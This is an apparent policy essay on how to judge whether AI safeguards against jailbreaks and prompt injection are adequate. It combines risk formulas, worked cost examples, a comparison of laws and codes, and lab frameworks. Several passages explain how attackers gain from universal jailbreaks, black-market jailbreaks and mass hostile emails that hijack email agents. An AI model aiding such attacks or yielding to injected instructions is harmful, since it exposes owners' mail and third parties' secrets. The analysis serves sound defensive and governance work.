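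The developer pays skilled testers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long each answer takes. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them so and adds to the recorded time however long a separate team needed to get around the identity checks. It leaves the tester's account open because a real ban would interrupt the test.

The developer then estimates the yearly risk as

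$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

Here $a$ is the expected number of attempts a year and $D$ is the damage a successful attempt would do. The function $f(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. The developer calculates $R$ without the assistant and with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk that the release adds.

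In this model, safeguards protect people by slowing attackers down. If an attacker could use $Q$ answers a day from an unguarded assistant, and getting $r$ answers past the safeguards takes extra time $E(r)$, then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some give up before then.

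Suppose a project needs 60 answers, an attacker can use two a day, and half of those still trying give up every 30 days. With an unguarded assistant, the project takes 30 days and 50% of attackers finish. If they must first spend 40 hours (five working days) finding a universal jailbreak, it takes 35 days and about 45% finish. If they instead need 12 narrow jailbreaks at 40 hours each, it takes 90 days and only 12.5% finish. A report that a jailbreak took 40 hours therefore means little unless it also includes how much the jailbreak unlocked. If someone publishes the technique, $E(r)$ falls almost to zero and the protection disappears.

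For this reason, the developer keeps testing after release. Clymer and colleagues suggest buying jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. But they chose the month arbitrarily and used example figures in the simulation, which they call a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

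The method is still useful because it makes a lab state its assumptions, which outsiders can then dispute. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that thresholds tied to measured results would make release decisions more transparent. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that such a case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm or when the harm comes too fast for a repair, and both are usually true of prompt injection.

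### A chatbot and an email agent

One hypothetical system is a chatbot with a jailbreak that took experts 40 hours to find and that gets answers to only one kind of dangerous question. Another is an email agent that can read, search and send its owner's mail, and that attackers hijack in 1% of attempts.

| Standard | Chatbot | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| No known bypass | Fails | Fails |
| Bypass costs more than it gains | Probably passes, until someone shares the technique | Fails, because hostile messages cost almost nothing |
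| No capability gain | Passes if the same answers are available elsewhere | Hard to apply, because the attacker gains access and not knowledge |
| Safety case | Could pass, if the lab allows for sharing of the technique | Could pass only if permissions keep the damage small |
| Fast detection and repair | Passes if the repair comes well before an attacker could finish | Fails everyone hijacked before the repair |

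Under an economic standard, a mitigation is adequate if it makes attacks unprofitable. If a message costs $c$, succeeds with probability $p$ and is worth $G$ to the attacker when it succeeds, the attack is profitable on average when $pG>c$. Suppose a message costs one cent and a hijacked inbox is worth $50. At a 1% success rate, each hijack costs the attacker $1 on average. To make the attack unprofitable, the lab would have to cut the success rate more than fiftyfold, to below 0.02%.

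Even that wouldn't protect the owner from every attack, because the attacker's gain can be much smaller than the owner's loss. A spiteful attacker who makes the agent delete ten years of the owner's mail earns nothing from it.

The capability standard gives an absurd result if a lab applies it literally. The email agent would pass, because hijacking it teaches the attacker nothing they couldn't look up. The agent fails if the lab instead asks what the attacker can now do, because the attacker had no access to the inbox before the hijack.

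Fixing a vulnerability after it is discovered works well against slow attacks. If someone needs weeks of a model's help to plan a poisoning, a fix that arrives within days will interrupt them, provided it keeps working. But an attacker who sends 10,000 hostile emails in an hour, with a 1% success rate, will hijack about 100 agents, and a fix the next day will only help people who haven't been attacked yet.

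These differences come from who is harmed and how. Misuse mostly threatens outsiders, and the attacker usually needs a long time, so a lab can reduce the danger by slowing the attacker down. An injection harms the lab's own customer, takes almost no effort to try, and may need to succeed only once. The Frontier Model Forum also treats the security of agents deployed for harmless purposes as a separate problem from criminals using agents to attack others.

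When testing for injection, a lab should therefore first ask what damage the worst hijack could do with the permissions the product ships with, and whether the owner could undo it. It should then consider the success rate, $p$. If an owner receives $n$ hostile messages a year and a hijack does average damage $L$, the expected yearly loss is $npL$. With 20 messages and a 1% rate, about one owner in five would have their agent hijacked each year. That may be fine for an agent that can only label messages, but few people would accept it from one that can forward their private files. An agent with a 0.1% rate and access to a bank account could be less adequately protected than the labelling agent with a 1% rate.

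One reasonable standard is whether owners would still turn the agent on if they knew the worst outcome and how often the mitigation fails against an attacker who adapts. Their consent isn't sufficient, because an inbox also holds other people's secrets. But asking this gives more say to the person who bears most of the loss, which none of the five standards does by itself.

### What laws and codes require

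The formal texts deal mainly with misuse and other large-scale dangers, and they mostly let the company choose its own threshold.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets the most detailed standard. Its section on the most advanced models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". It gives jailbreaking as an example but never names prompt injection. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which must include a safety margin in case people get round its safeguards. If a model's risk isn't acceptable by those criteria, the company must not release it, and may have to withdraw it if it is already on the market.

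The company must also give the EU's AI Office what amounts to a safety case, explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. Independent evaluators must usually test the model as well. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The Code is voluntary, but it offers companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, with powers that include recalling models.

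The Code covers models and not the systems built on them, so an email agent largely falls outside it, although companies must take those systems into account. The four risks that every company must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, none of which covers a hijacked assistant that leaks one firm's sales figures.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The law doesn't mention prompt injection or jailbreaking. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a framework describing how they set their danger thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors, and then follow it. The law doesn't specify the thresholds. A company can change its framework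 as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that exaggerated the strength of its weapons safeguards could therefore be breaking the law, even though it chose the safeguards itself.

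SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight can count, so in principle a mass hijacking of agents would qualify. But if each victim lost $500, a single incident would need more than two million victims to pass the $1 billion threshold. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but finding a universal jailbreak doesn't count as one unless it leads to harm or something else on the law's short list.

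New York's law started out stricter. The bill that passed in June 2025 required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). That would have let a court judge whether a company's threshold was reasonable. In March 2026, the state replaced this text with a version much closer to California's. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's statement of intent almost word for word. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

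The dispute over Fable 5 was the first test case for President Trump's June 2, 2026 executive order on AI. It produced no stated level of robustness for other labs to aim for.

Britain's guidance for developers, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, is clearer about method. It has five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether all this is sufficient. It covers misuse and gives new jailbreaks as a reason to reassess, but it doesn't cover prompt injection. The developer sets the requirement, and the institute recommends that third parties gather or review the evidence.

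One of the institute's sample requirements is that safeguards "must prevent" users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks. Taken literally, that allows no bypasses. The institute therefore sensibly advises developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. Testers can check a requirement that specifies, for example, "a novice with a month to spend".

The formal rule that best fits the email agent is in the UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which says an AI system should get permissions on other systems only "as required for functionality", and only after a risk assessment. Cline's agent, which sorted problem reports but could run any command, would have broken this rule whatever its attack success rate.

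### The labs' own thresholds

The three largest labs each have a framework that links stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the 2025 versions of these frameworks with the EU Code.

| Lab | Test for safeguards against misuse | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Robust to persistent attempts to misuse the model for weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic, using seven criteria |
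| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A safety case shows that the risk is acceptable | An internal governance body |

Anthropic's wording was the easiest to test because it described the attacker's behaviour. It also put the burden of proof on the lab. Anthropic explained when it first applied the standard that it needed the stronger safeguards unless it had shown that a model was far enough below the danger threshold. Google DeepMind asks for the fullest argument. OpenAI's test leaves the most to judgement, because "sufficiently" can be read in many ways. None of the three gives a minimum number of hours or dollars, and none addresses how often customers' agents may be hijacked.

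Competition can also lower these standards. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds, according to PC Gamer. It now promises to put safeguards in place, publish its evaluations and explain how it is handling the risks. It argued in part that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on.

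### Anthropic's pause in November

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

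At the same time, Amodei announced a separate delay, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this doesn't affect the models already on sale.

The release pause is significant because Anthropic judged its own safeguards insufficient and accepted a commercial cost, apparently without a government order. It also shows that Anthropic doesn't treat adequacy as fixed. Classifiers it considers good enough for Fable 5.2 may be too weak for a more capable successor, because a jailbreak of the successor would let an attacker do more.

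However, Amodei doesn't explain how far short the classifiers fell or what result would end the pause, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic improved the safeguards or lowered its standard before the next release. Publishing the target, even as a rough number of expert hours, would fix this without helping attackers much.

Critics think Anthropic's standards are too low. Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the essay's proposed legislation, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he calls the company's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate" and doubts that careful operation can make much more powerful systems safe. His criticism is mainly about future systems, since he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that a coalition organised by the Center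 for AI Safety had declared before the pause that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Much of the wider criticism concerns the use of AI to build more powerful AI. None of these criticisms directly addresses whether the classifiers were good enough.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A single day's trading is weak evidence, especially since the essay covered so much, but it doesn't support the idea that markets will always punish a lab for waiting.

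Amodei gave misuse as the reason for the pause. For prompt injection, a lab could often release the model and withhold only a specific permission, such as sending email to strangers, until the agent is robust enough to have it.

### Too strict or too lenient

When a lab's model is well ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can run without a lab's classifiers or account checks, strict safeguards protect the public until those models catch up. This gives time to repair software or prepare other defences. A common objection is that strict standards push people towards open-weight models. This is a good argument when the two models are equally capable, because blocking dangerous help that a downloaded model also gives mostly inconveniences honest users. The EU Code applies similar reasoning to theft, exempting a model from its security rules if a more capable one is already available to download.

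It's unclear how many people would switch. After the backlash over Fable 5's hidden downgrades, which Fortune covered, Anthropic made the downgrades visible but kept the restriction. Complaints like these show that strict safeguards annoy customers, but they don't show that customers leave.

A user who moves an email agent to an open-weight model to escape constant approval prompts could be more exposed to prompt injection. In Google DeepMind's agent-swarm tests, the open-weight models were far easier to hijack than Gemini 4 Argon. Labs should discourage such switching by choosing restrictions that users rarely notice, such as blocking uploads to a stranger's account.

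The opposite objection is that lenient standards let developers judge their own compliance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and notes that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a form of external accountability. Under SB 53, that accountability is partly circular, because the state holds a company to rules that the company wrote and can rewrite. The EU Code is better in this respect because a company has to defend its threshold to a regulator and usually has to let outsiders test the model.

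Johnson reports that Anthropic now gives three outside testers, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, "employee-like access" to its models, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. Testers with that access can check whether a jailbreak really takes 40 hours, but they can't decide whether 40 hours is enough, because that depends on how much risk the public should bear. For weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, a public body should make that decision after hearing from the labs and the defenders who would lose access.

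Liability could play a larger role for prompt injection. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation shouldn't shield companies from lawsuits when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability can't ensure safety alone, because the incentives are misaligned. That is clearly true of a catastrophe, where the damage could exceed everything the lab owns. A hijacked email agent is more like an ordinary faulty product, because the customer is known and the loss can often be measured. But some victims will never notice the theft, and terms of service may limit what they can claim.

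A lab could also promise to compensate customers whose agents are hijacked. If it had a million customers who each received 20 hostile messages a year, and 1% of those messages succeeded, it would face about 200,000 claims a year, costing $100 million at $500 each. A lab unwilling to pay that much should not ask its customers to bear the same loss.
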